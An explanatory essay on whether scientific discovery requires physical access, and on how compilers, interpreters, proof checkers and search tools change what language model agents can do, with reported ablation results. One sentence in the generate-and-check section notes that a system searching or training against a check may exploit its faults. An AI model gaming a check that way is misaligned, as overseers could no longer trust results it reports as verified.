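# Does scientific discovery require access to the physical world, and what do tools do for language model agents?

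## What exactly is in dispute?

Scientists use language models to search the literature, write and run analysis code, prove theorems, propose hypotheses and, in a few laboratories, choose the next experiment. Most of these systems have no body, no senses and no instruments. Some writers conclude that such systems cannot make real discoveries, or at least none about nature. Others reply that scientists do a good deal of their work at a desk, with a computer and other people's data, and that a program can do much of that work.

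Part of the dispute is ancient. Chalmers (2024) recounts in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding* that Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, while Plato believed that we could think about the forms before we had senses or a body. A newer part is about whether money meant to speed up science should go to better reasoning or to robots and laboratories.

### The systems and their tools

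A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. It answers a question by repeating that prediction, one word or piece of a word at a time. On its own it can only produce text, so it cannot look anything up or run the code it writes.

A tool is a program or instrument outside the model that the model can call and that returns its output to the model as text or images. A language model agent is a language model running in a loop that acts through a tool, reads the result and acts again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

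A compiler translates source code, the text programmers write, into an executable program and reports any errors that prevent the translation. A code interpreter runs code that the model has written and returns the output or the error message. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a formal mathematical proof and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. All three work entirely inside a computer. A thermometer or a pipetting robot can be a tool in the same sense if software connects it to the model, so we can infer little about an agent's access to the physical world from the fact that it has tools.

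### Three claims

The statement that an AI without a body cannot make discoveries runs together at least three claims.

The conceptual claim is that new theories need sensory experience. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) defends this claim for the physical sciences, arguing that a language model lacks the sensory grounding that let Einstein arrive at new axioms. In *Abduction Without a Body*, Farmer (2026) replies that at least one kind of hypothesis, that two separately developed structures are the same object, needs only a diagram or notation that makes the match visible.

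The evidential claim is that new knowledge about nature needs new measurements. Chaotropy's *Non-Physical Intelligence Has A Ceiling*, a newsletter essay by a physician, states, "Only a new physical measurement can extend what we know". *Do It Like Darwin*, an essay on a discussion forum, replies that the materials for the theory of natural selection existed before Darwin put them together.

The practical claim is that experiments limit the speed of progress. Chaotropy also makes this claim, arguing that faster thinking does not speed up experiments, which run at the pace of physical events. It attributes the opposing view to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who suggested in 2001 that a thousand artificial scientists, each a thousand times cleverer and faster than a person, might make a thousand years of progress in one year.

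The practical claim is a matter of degree. Suppose that thinking takes up a share *s* of the time a project needs, and that thinking becomes instantaneous. The project then takes 1 − *s* of its former time, which is a speed-up of 1/(1 − *s*). It goes twice as fast if thinking was half the work, and ten times as fast if thinking was nine tenths. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) suggests that in pure mathematics perhaps 90% of the bottleneck lies in intelligence and routine labour, and that a tenfold acceleration is plausible. Those are one blogger's guesses, but they illustrate how a field whose "experiments" take little time may escape a limit that slows other fields.

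None of the three claims entails another. Someone could believe that a mind without senses might devise a theory of gravity, yet insist that nobody would know it was true until astronomers had observed starlight bending. Someone else could accept that new measurements are indispensable but deny that they limit the pace of discovery, because in some fields instruments produce data faster than anyone can analyse it. Zahavy defends the conceptual claim with a case that also shows how the claims differ. In his account, Einstein had hardly any anomalous data to work from and formed his theory without new measurements, years before the decisive observations.

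Zahavy's conceptual claim is narrower than its philosophical predecessor, the thesis that thinking of any kind requires having had the capacity to sense. Chalmers argues against that broader thesis. Zahavy allows that language models find patterns in data and are fast becoming good at deduction, and his proposed remedy is meant for sciences that study external material reality. One can agree with Chalmers that a being without senses could do arithmetic and still wonder whether it could have thought of general relativity.

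### Proposing a hypothesis and testing it

"Discovery" is an awkward word for this debate because it covers both having an idea and finding out that the idea is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* gives its narrowest meaning as the moment of insight and its broadest as any successful piece of science. In 1840, William Whewell wrote that discovery includes a "happy thought", the work of binding known facts together under it, and the verification of the result. Most later philosophers moved verification out of discovery and into a separate "context of justification", and many of them regarded the happy thought as a leap that no method could teach.

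In a scientific discovery, the idea can come before or after the evidence. *The Change-Driver Account of Scientific Discovery* (Duerr and Mills, 2023) takes up a contrast from the historian Thomas Kuhn. Physicists had a theoretical place ready for the neutrino before anyone detected one. But a number of astronomers had observed Uranus, on several occasions, before Lexell identified it as a planet, and they lacked only the right description of what they had seen.

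Whether a system without instruments could be a discoverer depends on whose definition one uses. The philosopher Hudson, whose account Duerr and Mills examine, requires the discoverer of an object to have a description good enough to identify it, demonstrate materially that something satisfies the description, find something new to the relevant community, and be right. An agent that can only reason fails the requirement of material demonstration, as does a theorist working with pencil and paper. Duerr and Mills reject this account. They count problems and solutions that have advanced scientific knowledge as discoveries, and their standard examples include both X-rays and Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They leave open whether an AI could be a discoverer in its own right or only somebody's tool.

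RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) describes a case that would be hard to dismiss, in which a model makes an original prediction of some important phenomenon and a laboratory later confirms it. Other people test what the model proposes. But in mathematics, according to the same commentary, a computer can verify a suitably precise theorem from beginning to end. One system can then both propose the result and prove it.

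For claims about nature, it is safer to drop the word "discovery" and ask separately what it takes to arrive at a hypothesis and what it takes to know that it is true. The conceptual claim is about arriving at a hypothesis. The evidential claim is much more plausible about knowing than about arriving, because people plainly form hypotheses from data collected years earlier. But a hypothesis can be brilliant and wrong, and several incompatible ones may fit the same old data, so Whewell had reason to include verification in discovery.

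### Who has to do the measuring?

A person can arrive at knowledge that depends on measurement without having taken the measurement. The expanding universe, the main historical case in Duerr and Mills, is an example. Light from distant galaxies is shifted towards the red, and the shift increases with distance. Duerr and Mills would name that relation after Slipher, Hubble and Humason, and would credit Georges Lemaître with interpreting it as an expansion of the universe. Lemaître worked from other people's redshifts and distances, and his interpretation is not valued any less for that.

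Weather forecasting divides the labour similarly. The program that computes the forecast needs fresh measurements several times a day but takes none itself. According to Chaotropy, the European forecasting centre receives around 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million pass quality control and reach the forecasting system.

Farmer makes a parallel distinction for the conceptual claim. He grants that scientific diagrams and notations may well be the work of people with bodies, but says a reader needs no body to use them. If the defenders of embodiment mean only that people with bodies built this library of diagrams and notations, he sees no disagreement left, because developers already train language models on it.

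"Someone must have measured" is thus a far weaker claim than "this agent must measure", and evidence for the first does not establish the second. Chaotropy moves from the first to the second without justifying the step. The essay's argument supports, at most, the conclusion that somebody has to keep measuring, yet it ends by calling for AI that can measure and experiment in real time itself. An agent without sensors can still get fresh measurements by sending a request to a laboratory and reading the reply. Direct control may still be worth having, perhaps for speed or because a written reply leaves out details that turn out to matter, but showing this would take separate evidence.

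### Computed consequences and measurements

What are the prime factors of 8,051? And what is the electrical resistance of a particular piece of wire on a particular bench?

The factors of 8051 are 83 and 97. They follow from the number and the rules of arithmetic, so anyone can work them out without observing the world. This is a computed consequence, a result that follows from what someone has already specified and that running a program can reveal. The resistance of a wire is a measurement, a result that also depends on how the world is.

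The second question, unlike the first, can't be answered by calculation alone, even though physics supplies a formula. Resistance equals resistivity times length divided by cross-section, *R* = ρ*L*/*A*, which gives about 0.17 ohms for ten metres of pure copper wire with a cross-section of one square millimetre at room temperature. But somebody had to measure the resistivity of copper, and somebody has to measure the length and thickness of this wire. If the copper is impure or the wire is hot, the answer will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. We can calculate new and valuable conclusions from old measurements, but we can't check by calculation that those measurements hold for the object we are studying.

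Even when we know all the rules of a system, their consequences can be new to us and very hard to compute. Multiplying two large primes is fast, but recovering them from the product may take longer than anyone can wait. Chaotropy therefore goes too far in suggesting that a powerful machine can completely conquer a closed system of rules. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every statement of formal logic, whether it is provable.

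Some results combine computation with measurement. Suppose an agent writes a program to sort a million numbers and times it. The sorted list and the number of comparisons are computed consequences, but the running time is a physical measurement. It depends on the processor, the memory, the temperature of the chip and whatever else the computer is doing, so a second run will give a slightly different figure. An agent with only a code interpreter and a clock can therefore measure one small part of the physical world, the computer running its code, and this is the part that matters for research into faster software.

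### Grades of access

There are several arrangements between a language model with no tools and a robotic laboratory, and people who argue about "AI without physical access" often don't specify which one they mean.

| Grade of access | What the agent can do | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Write and reread its own text | Its own inferences |
| Computation | Run programs, compile code, check proofs | Computed consequences, and timings of the computer |
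| Recorded data | Search and analyse existing measurements | Measurements that others chose and took |
| Simulated experiments | Set conditions in a program that imitates some system | Computed consequences of the simulator's rules |
| Experiments on request | Ask people to carry out an experiment | New measurements, when people get round to them |
| Instruments under its control | Operate sensors and machines directly | New measurements |

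Even in the reasoning-only case, a model draws on what people have measured, because its training text is full of experimental results. It cannot consult the original measurements or add new ones. The boundary of the recorded-data case is also unclear. A live feed like the weather centre's keeps delivering new measurements, but a program that only receives the feed cannot choose what the instruments measure next.

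Simulated experiments are the hardest to classify. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, describe a trial at ARIA, a British research funding agency. They built a language model agent called Albert and put it into five virtual worlds (chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference), each with about five invented laws that differ from those on Earth. Albert's tools are three to six mock instruments. It takes baseline readings, proposes several hypotheses, picks one to test, runs the experiment and repeats the cycle for up to 24 hours. In the best of three runs, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 found all five chemical laws; in ecology, physics and genetics, neither it nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five.

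Albert has to set conditions and observe the results to get these readings, much as an experimenter does, because it cannot work them out by thinking. But every reading comes from rules that Rowstron and Chadha put into the program, sometimes with random noise added. No amount of work in the virtual chemistry world would reveal anything about real chemicals. The trial is evidence about skill in experimenting, and Rowstron and Chadha caution that their worlds are not real laboratories.

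Physical access is the ability to obtain new measurements of the world. Its most basic form is experiments on request, and its fullest form is the closed-loop laboratory, in which software chooses each experiment from earlier results and machines carry it out. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a near example, the A-Lab in Berkeley, which combines robotics with an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next round.

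Climbing this ladder helps with some of the three claims but not others. Zahavy proposes to remedy the missing sensory experience with a world model, a learned simulator in which an agent could act out a thought experiment such as cutting the cable of a lift, but this would yield no new measurements. A spectrometer that returns a column of figures does provide new measurements, though it gives the agent nothing like the sensation of falling.

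## How does a tool change what a language model can do?

A spectrometer and a code interpreter both affect a language model through the text it reads. The harness adds the tool's output to that text before the model writes its next word. Calling a tool does not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training. A tool therefore helps only by adding something to the text that the model would not reliably have written without it.

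### The agent loop

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop for a model that solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter. The model begins by writing about the problem in ordinary prose. To calculate something, it writes code between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the harness pauses the model, extracts the code and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do little damage. The harness then adds the output, or the error message if the program crashed, to the context, which is all the text the model takes into account when it predicts what comes next. The model then continues, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer.

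The model only writes requests, and the harness determines which of them have any effect. The context also has a limited length, measured in tokens (the words or pieces of words that models read and write), so a correct program may still be useless to the model if it prints a million lines.

Here is a small example. Someone asks for a C program that prints the mean of a list of whole numbers, and the model writes this:

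```c
#include <stdio.h>
double mean(int *x, int n);

int main(void) {
    int x[] = {1, 2};
    printf("%.1f\n", mean(x, 2));
}
```

The second line declares a function named `mean`, but the program never defines it. The harness runs gcc, a widely used C compiler, and adds its error message to the context: undefined reference to `mean`. The message names the missing piece, and the model supplies it:

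```c
double mean(int *x, int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += x[i];
    return sum / n;
}
```

Now the program compiles, but it prints 1.0, although the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. In C, dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, so 3 divided by 2 gives 1. The compiler reports no error because this is legal C and often what a programmer wants. A test that compares the program's output with 1.5 reveals the mistake, and once the mismatch is in the context, the model can change the last line to `return (double)sum / n;`. A test with 2 and 4 would have missed the mistake, because the faulty function returns the correct mean of 3.

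The compiler checks the program against the rules of C, but only the test checks whether it does what somebody wanted. To write the test, somebody had to know that the answer should be 1.5. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) built a compile-and-repair loop of this kind and assessed separately whether programs compiled and whether they were correct.

### What the returned text supplies

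The simplest benefit is exact calculation. A language model predicts the digits of a sum much as it predicts words, and it makes more mistakes as the numbers grow. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) replaced one number in each of a set of primary-school word problems with a random integer of up to seven digits. When the model reasoned in prose, its success rate fell from 65.6% on the original problems to 23.1% on the altered ones. When the same model wrote a program and Python did the calculation, the rate fell only from 72.0% to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 problems they checked, the prose reasoning was nearly identical for both versions, so the errors came mostly from the arithmetic.

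The interpreter's answer is computed from the program, so it is only as good as the program. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program as written, so it doesn't catch a mistake made in turning the problem into code.

Programs also carry out procedures too long to write out in prose. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a thousand steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. A two-line loop does the thousand steps without that risk, though it too only computes the consequences of what it is given.

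A compiler, a test or a proof assistant gives a model an outside check on its guesses. A model that rereads its own work uses the same parameters that produced its errors, so it may well repeat them. A compiler or proof assistant instead computes its result from the text and a fixed set of rules. The proof assistant Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but successful compilation cannot show that the statement correctly expresses the original problem (*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, 2025).

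Search engines and databases supply stored facts, including other people's measurements. *VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) describes a group of agents that test medical hypotheses on two public collections of MRI scans, one of 150 people's hearts and one of 501 patients' brain tumours. One tool outlines the relevant organ or tumour in each scan. The agents then write code that measures the outlines and runs a statistical test, and they revise the code if it fails. The scans are recorded measurements, but the tumour volumes and test result computed from them can reveal something that nobody knew when the scans were taken.

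The last benefit is memory. A model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless the harness saves it and puts it back into the context. Stoffl and colleagues' agents save their plan, outlines, code and statistics as files that later steps can use. Memory preserves computed consequences and measurements but adds no new information of either kind.

### How a check turns guessing into search

If a model solves a problem on only one attempt in a hundred, asking it a hundred times doesn't help much, because somebody still has to pick out the right answer. Taking the most common answer can help when the model is right fairly often. Gao and colleagues raised their score on the original word problems from 72.0% to 80.4% by taking the most common of 40 answers. But this method fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

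A reliable check changes this completely. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and the check identifies it.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
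| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the model needs roughly 3/*p* attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, or about 300 if *p* is 1%. Whether that is practical depends largely on how long each check takes. Running 300 one-second tests takes five minutes, while running 300 week-long experiments one after another would take almost six years. An unreliable source of ideas is therefore far more useful in programming than in a field where each idea must be tested in a laboratory.

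The formula overestimates the chance of success because a model's attempts are rarely independent. They come from the same parameters and share the same weaknesses. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of attempts at half of its problems and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 10%, and for that rate the table gives over 99.9% after a hundred attempts. But the model will solve only about half of the problems, however many attempts it makes.

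In an experiment by Kjellberg and colleagues, the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, produced a program that compiled on its first attempt for 241 of 699 tasks (34%). If each attempt had independently had a 34% chance of success, the model would have produced a compiling program for about 615 tasks within five attempts. It did so for only 267, even though it received the compiler's error message before each new attempt.

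Faults in the check do a different kind of damage. If the check rejects half of the correct answers, the search takes about twice as long but still ends with a correct one. Accepting wrong answers is worse. Let *f* be the fraction of wrong answers that the check accepts, and suppose that it accepts every correct answer and that the search stops at the first acceptance. The accepted answer is then correct with probability

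*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 1% and *f* at 5%, an accepted answer is only about 17% likely to be correct, even though the check catches 95% of wrong answers. Raising that to 91% requires a check that passes no more than one wrong answer in a thousand. More attempts don't change this probability, because the expression does not include *k*. The calculation also assumes that wrong answers pass only by accident, but a system that searches or trains against a check may exploit its faults.

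### From prompting to training

Some early systems got models to use tools simply by showing them how in the prompt. Gao and colleagues put a few worked examples before each problem, with the solutions written as programs. The harness ran the model's program once, at the end, and returned nothing to the model, so there was no feedback loop.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model use the results of its actions to decide what to do next. Their prompt contained handwritten examples that alternated between thoughts, actions and the resulting observations, and a large Google model continued the pattern without further training. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it or give an answer. On a test of judging whether claims are true, the model scored 60.9% with access to Wikipedia and 56.3% when reasoning from memory. On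 questions that required combining several pages, it did slightly worse with Wikipedia, scoring 27.4% against 29.4%.

A hand count of errors on those multi-page questions shows why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model worked from memory and for none when it could search, but other kinds of failure took their place. With search, 23% of the failures followed a lookup that returned nothing useful, and 47% were reasoning errors, including repeating the same step over and over.

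The later paper *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questioned whether alternating thought and action caused the gains. In AlfWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, it attributed success to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. Even small changes, such as using synonyms in the examples, could disrupt performance. If that is right, much of the solution came from the prompt.

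Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, taught a language model to use tools through training rather than prompting. They had the model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. In a sentence stating that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, the calculator's output of 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict, so the call is kept. They then trained the model on the text with these calls included, and it learned to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a calendar. Only the calendar provided current information about the world, namely today's date.

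This method kept a call if it helped to predict existing text, whether or not it would help anyone solve a problem. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards its attempts receive, ties tool use to results. Feng and colleagues first trained a model on worked solutions in which code replaced calculation by hand. They then let it attempt problems with a live interpreter, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. They gave no separate reward for writing code or for code that ran, so the model had to learn by trial and error when a call was useful.

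On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, the model scored 26.7% before this training, 40.9% after training on the worked solutions and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. A version trained by reinforcement learning in text alone scored 40.0%. By the end of training, the model used code on nearly 98% of problems, called the interpreter earlier and had begun to repair its own faulty code. Its answers were 40% shorter than before reinforcement learning.

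*Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) also uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when and how to call an interpreter. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had trained both models in the same way to reason about when to use tools. With Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME. OpenAI said that having a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier and cautioned against comparing this score with those achieved without one.

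### A formal argument that tools extend a model's reach

On one theoretical account, reinforcement learning in text alone makes a model more likely to produce good solutions that it could already produce, but can't discover a solution to which the original model gives a probability of zero. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a tool lets a model exceed this limit, and they offer two proofs.

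The proof about probabilities compares the solutions that a model produces with at least some small probability *ε*, with and without a tool. The tool is a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new query with a random string of *m* binary digits and always gives the same answer to the same query. If a problem requires the oracle's answer, a model with access can query the oracle, but the same model without access has to guess and is right with probability 2^−*m*. So if the model writes a complete solution with probability *P* when it has the oracle, it does so with probability *P* × 2^−*m* without it. With 20 digits, that is about a million times less likely. One can therefore choose an *ε* between these two probabilities, so that the model reaches the threshold only when it has the oracle.

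The proof assumes that the tool is deterministic, that both systems use the same underlying model, and that the missing string is impossible to work out by reasoning. The last assumption makes the oracle more like a measuring instrument than like Python, whose results a model could in principle work out in text, given enough steps.

Lin and Xu address that possibility by counting tokens. They call a strategy feasible if the model has some chance of carrying it out within a budget of *B* tokens, which covers the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. A program can check ten million numbers one by one with a loop of a few dozen tokens, and a larger range doesn't need a longer loop. Doing the same in prose takes at least one token per number, so for any budget that fits the program, some ranges are too large to check in prose. A model with an interpreter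 can still choose to write prose, so its feasible strategies include all those available without the tool, as well as some that are feasible only with it.

This is convincing within its scope, but the theorem is about strategies, and a text-only model may reach the same answer with a different one. Adding the numbers from 1 to *N* in prose takes *N* steps, but the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2 takes one line, and Lin and Xu's definitions treat the formula as a different strategy. The number of tokens also stays constant only if the data are kept out of the context. One of their examples is a system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, which has a million coefficients, so the program is short only if it can read them from a file or generate them. The budget also covers tokens but not running time, and a five-line program can easily take too long to be practical.

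Lin and Xu also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to use Python and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. On 15.4% of the problems, it found a correct answer where the text-only model failed in all 256 of its attempts. The reverse happened on 1.8%. This is the generate-and-check calculation with the benchmark's answer key as a perfect check. But the tool-using model had also been through extra reinforcement learning that the text-only model had not, which could account for some of the difference. Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that such training in text alone does not raise success over many attempts, which makes the tool the more likely cause but does not prove it.

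The advantage was still about nine percentage points on the problems that another language model had rated least suited to an algorithm. In one solution, the model derived a candidate value, √3, from a simple case and used code to test it on further cases. The tests did not prove the value was correct, but they gave the model a reason to stop exploring, and it then turned to an algebraic proof.

### Which habits make an interpreter useful?

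Models differ greatly in how well they use the same code interpreter. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of similar size on symbolic puzzles. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 10.3%. Another language model then examined the solutions for particular habits. The strongest model checked intermediate results and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its solutions. It abandoned a failing approach and tried another in 44%, compared with 9% and 7% for the weaker two. All three regularly broke problems into smaller parts, so that habit did not distinguish the strongest model from the others.

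A stronger model might have these habits and solve more puzzles without the habits causing its success. To test whether the habits help, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues rewrote the worked solutions used in training to display them, then trained three models on these solutions and afterwards with reinforcement learning. Average scores on three mathematics tests rose from 44.7 to 49.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6 to 52.8 for its programming variant, but fell from 74.0 to 65.6 for Qwen3-8B.

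This is probably because Qwen3-8B had already been trained extensively in reasoning, and the new examples disturbed what it had learned. Its answers became much shorter after training on worked solutions, with or without the added habits. With the habits added, words such as "wait" and "check" also became rarer in its final answers. The base version, which lacked that earlier training, did improve with the rewritten examples. Making a model reason for longer does not replace these habits. When the researchers inserted the word "wait" twice to make Qwen3-8B continue, its score fell slightly in five of six puzzle categories and did not rise in the sixth.

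## How much do tools improve performance on technical tasks?

Researchers can measure how much a tool helps by running the same model on the same tasks with and without it, an experiment called an ablation. Removing a tool often removes other things too, such as extra attempts or extra text to work from, and these may account for part of the difference.

### A compiler for sixteen models

Kjellberg and colleagues tested the effect of a compiler on 16 open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The 699 tasks came from RosettaCode, a public collection of programming problems. Without the compiler, a model had one attempt at writing a C program for each task. With the compiler, it had up to five attempts, and received gcc's error message and its own faulty program before each retry.

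Every model produced more programs that compiled. The smallest gain was 5.3 percentage points and the largest 79.4. These are six of the sixteen:

| Model | Parameters | Compiled without gcc feedback | Compiled with it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 2 | 135 million | 2.9% | 12.7% | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 32.9% | 38.2% | 5.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 18.0% | 97.4% | 79.4 |
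| Code Llama | 7 billion | 48.2% | 78.8% | 30.6 |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 84.7% | 98.3% | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 92.0% | 99.9% | 7.9 |

The feedback worked best when the error message identified the fault. On the tasks that benefited most, undefined references fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%. About two thirds of the undefined references came from programs with no `main` function, which a C program needs as its starting point. Programs in the wrong language, usually Python, fell by only 44%, probably because gcc treats a Python program as badly broken C and reports errors in individual symbols.

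The design doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of retries. Kjellberg and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving the baseline five attempts as well. If *p* is the share of programs that compiled without feedback, five independent attempts could have raised that share to at most 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. For Qwen 3 4B, this limit is 63%, well below the 97.4% it reached with the compiler. For each of the other 15 models, the limit is higher than the score with the compiler, so retries could explain the whole gain. They probably don't, because some tasks are much harder than others, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from gcc's feedback.

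Qwen 3 4B changed 338 lines on average between its first and second attempts, while Phi-4 changed four and Llama 3.3 eight. This looks more like writing a missing program than repairing a faulty one. The first prompt told the model to provide only code, whereas the repair prompt asked for code in a marked block, which is what the harness looks for. A reminder about the format might have produced much of the improvement without a compiler.

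Besides checking whether the programs compiled, Kjellberg and colleagues compared them with RosettaCode's own solutions using several measures of similarity, and for most models the scores barely changed. These scores are weak evidence of whether correctness changed, since two correct programs can look quite different and a wrong one can differ from a correct one by a single character.

They also checked the programs for three tasks by hand. The number of correct programs rose from 12 of 48 without the compiler to 16 with it. Seven programs became correct and three stopped being correct, a difference that could easily be chance. The number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but programs that failed to compile counted as incorrect, so some of this drop comes from the higher compilation rate. Three tasks is also a very small sample. With the compiler, the smallest model solved the task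 the researchers considered hardest, and the largest model failed it.

### What a fair ablation needs

In this loop, gcc does two jobs. It picks out the first program that compiles, and it gives the model information about what went wrong in the others. A fuller experiment would separate these jobs by adding one thing at a time, with the same model, the same instructions and the same allowance of tokens:

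| Version of the experiment | What the model receives after a failed attempt | What the step from the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Nothing | |
| Five attempts, last one counts | Its own program | Extra attempts |
| Five attempts, stop when one compiles | Its own program and the word "failed" | The compiler as a check |
| The same, with a placebo | An error message from some other program | Having a message to read |
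| The same, with real feedback | The error message from its own program | The information in the message |

The score should come from tests withheld from the model. Scoring by the number of programs that compile favours versions of the model that have a compiler, because they keep revising their code until it compiles.

The researcher also needs to repeat each version several times, because a model can succeed on one run and fail on the next even when nothing has changed. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) ran every condition five times, and run-to-run variation still made up 38% to 89% of the variance in the measured effect on a task.

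### A placebo for search tools

Bellam's experiment is about code localization, or finding the functions a programmer must change to fix a reported problem. The main test used 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in public Python projects. An attempt succeeded if the first ten locations the model submitted covered every function the actual fix changed.

Nine open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families did the tasks. They could always read files and search them for a given string. Some versions of the experiment added a semantic search, which returns the ten functions or classes closest in meaning to a query, or tools that look up which parts of the code contain or call others. In the placebo version, the model had all these extra tools, with the same names and output format, but they returned functions and classes picked at random from the project.

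The study was pre-registered. Bellam fixed the hypotheses, statistical tests and success criteria before the runs began, though the entry in the public registry came after the main runs, before anyone had looked at the results. The table shows results for the Qwen3 models, with gains calculated from unrounded scores.

| Qwen3 model | Text search only | All tools | Gain over text search | Gain over placebo |
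|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.3% | 7.2% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 8.9% | 16.6% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 4 billion | 11.4% | 21.4% | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| 8 billion | 15.7% | 22.5% | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 14 billion | 28.2% | 35.4% | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 32 billion | 28.9% | 31.4% | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The largest model's gain narrowly missed the pre-registered threshold for statistical significance. The two small Gemma 4 models gained 8.1 and 6.6 points. The larger Gemma 4 model, with 12 billion parameters, gained almost nothing, but it failed to submit an answer in 55% of its attempts, so its result is weak evidence about the tools' effect.

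Most models did no better or worse with the placebo than with text search alone. Two small models did worse with it, by 2.0 and 4.4 points, so adding a tool that returns useless results can lower performance. Eight of the nine models did better with the real tools than with the placebo, so the improvement must have come from what the tools returned. Nearly all of it came from semantic search. For most models, adding the tools for tracing connections in the code produced no measurable further improvement.

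Part of the measured gain comes from formatting. The extra tools print each location in the form the model has to submit, so a small model can copy it. At 4 billion parameters, 44% of attempts with text search alone included at least one valid location, compared with 83% with all the tools. Among attempts that included one, the gain shrinks to 2.4 points. But the placebo printed locations in the same format and didn't help, and the 4-billion-parameter model still gained 18 points when the score required only the right files, which are much easier to write correctly. The semantic search also uses a second language model to identify code that is close in meaning, so some of the benefit comes from that model's knowledge.

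### Can a tool replace a larger model?

With gcc, 97.4% of Qwen 3 4B's programs compiled, compared with 92.0% for the larger Llama 3.3 without gcc and 99.9% for Llama 3.3 with it. Qwen 3 4B was also the only model whose three hand-checked programs were all correct. Kjellberg and colleagues conclude that Qwen 3 4B with a compiler can replace larger models such as Llama 3.3, and can run on a laptop. The results partly support this, but nobody has a reason to withhold gcc from the larger model, since it is free and compiles a short program in a fraction of a second.

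Bellam also tested whether a small model with more tools could match a larger one on code localization. Over 1,250 tasks, Qwen3-4B with all the tools scored 4.6 points lower than Qwen3-32B with text search alone. Bellam required good evidence that the small model was less than five points behind to count it as a match. The result did not meet that standard, because the data were compatible with a shortfall of 6.0 points. The gap also depended on the prompt's wording. On the 500 main tasks, it was 7.4 points with the original prompt, and 4.3 and 0.4 points with two paraphrases.

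A large model gains less from extra tools because it usually finds the relevant code with text search alone. Using only text search, Qwen3-32B retrieved the relevant functions in 63% of attempts, compared with 37% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 27% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The extra tools raised these rates by about 5, 23 and 24 percentage points, respectively.

Models often fail to recognise the right code when they see it, and a better search tool can't fix that. In a follow-up planned after the main results were known, Bellam put the relevant functions into a ten-line search result that each model received before its first move. Compared with a list of irrelevant functions, this raised the score by 6.9 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 16.4 points for the 4-billion one and 21.4 points for the 32-billion one. After adjusting for how often each model would have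 seen the code anyway, the smallest model used the hint about 9% of the time and the largest about 40%.

The trend with size depends on the harness as well. When the models had to do everything through a command line, the extra tools raised Qwen3-32B's score by 10.2 points, almost as much as the 12.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The large model seems to have been much worse at finding code with the plain command line, so the tools could improve its score more. But the tools helped less when Qwen3-4B was allowed to think at length before acting, with its gain falling from 10.1 points to 5.2.

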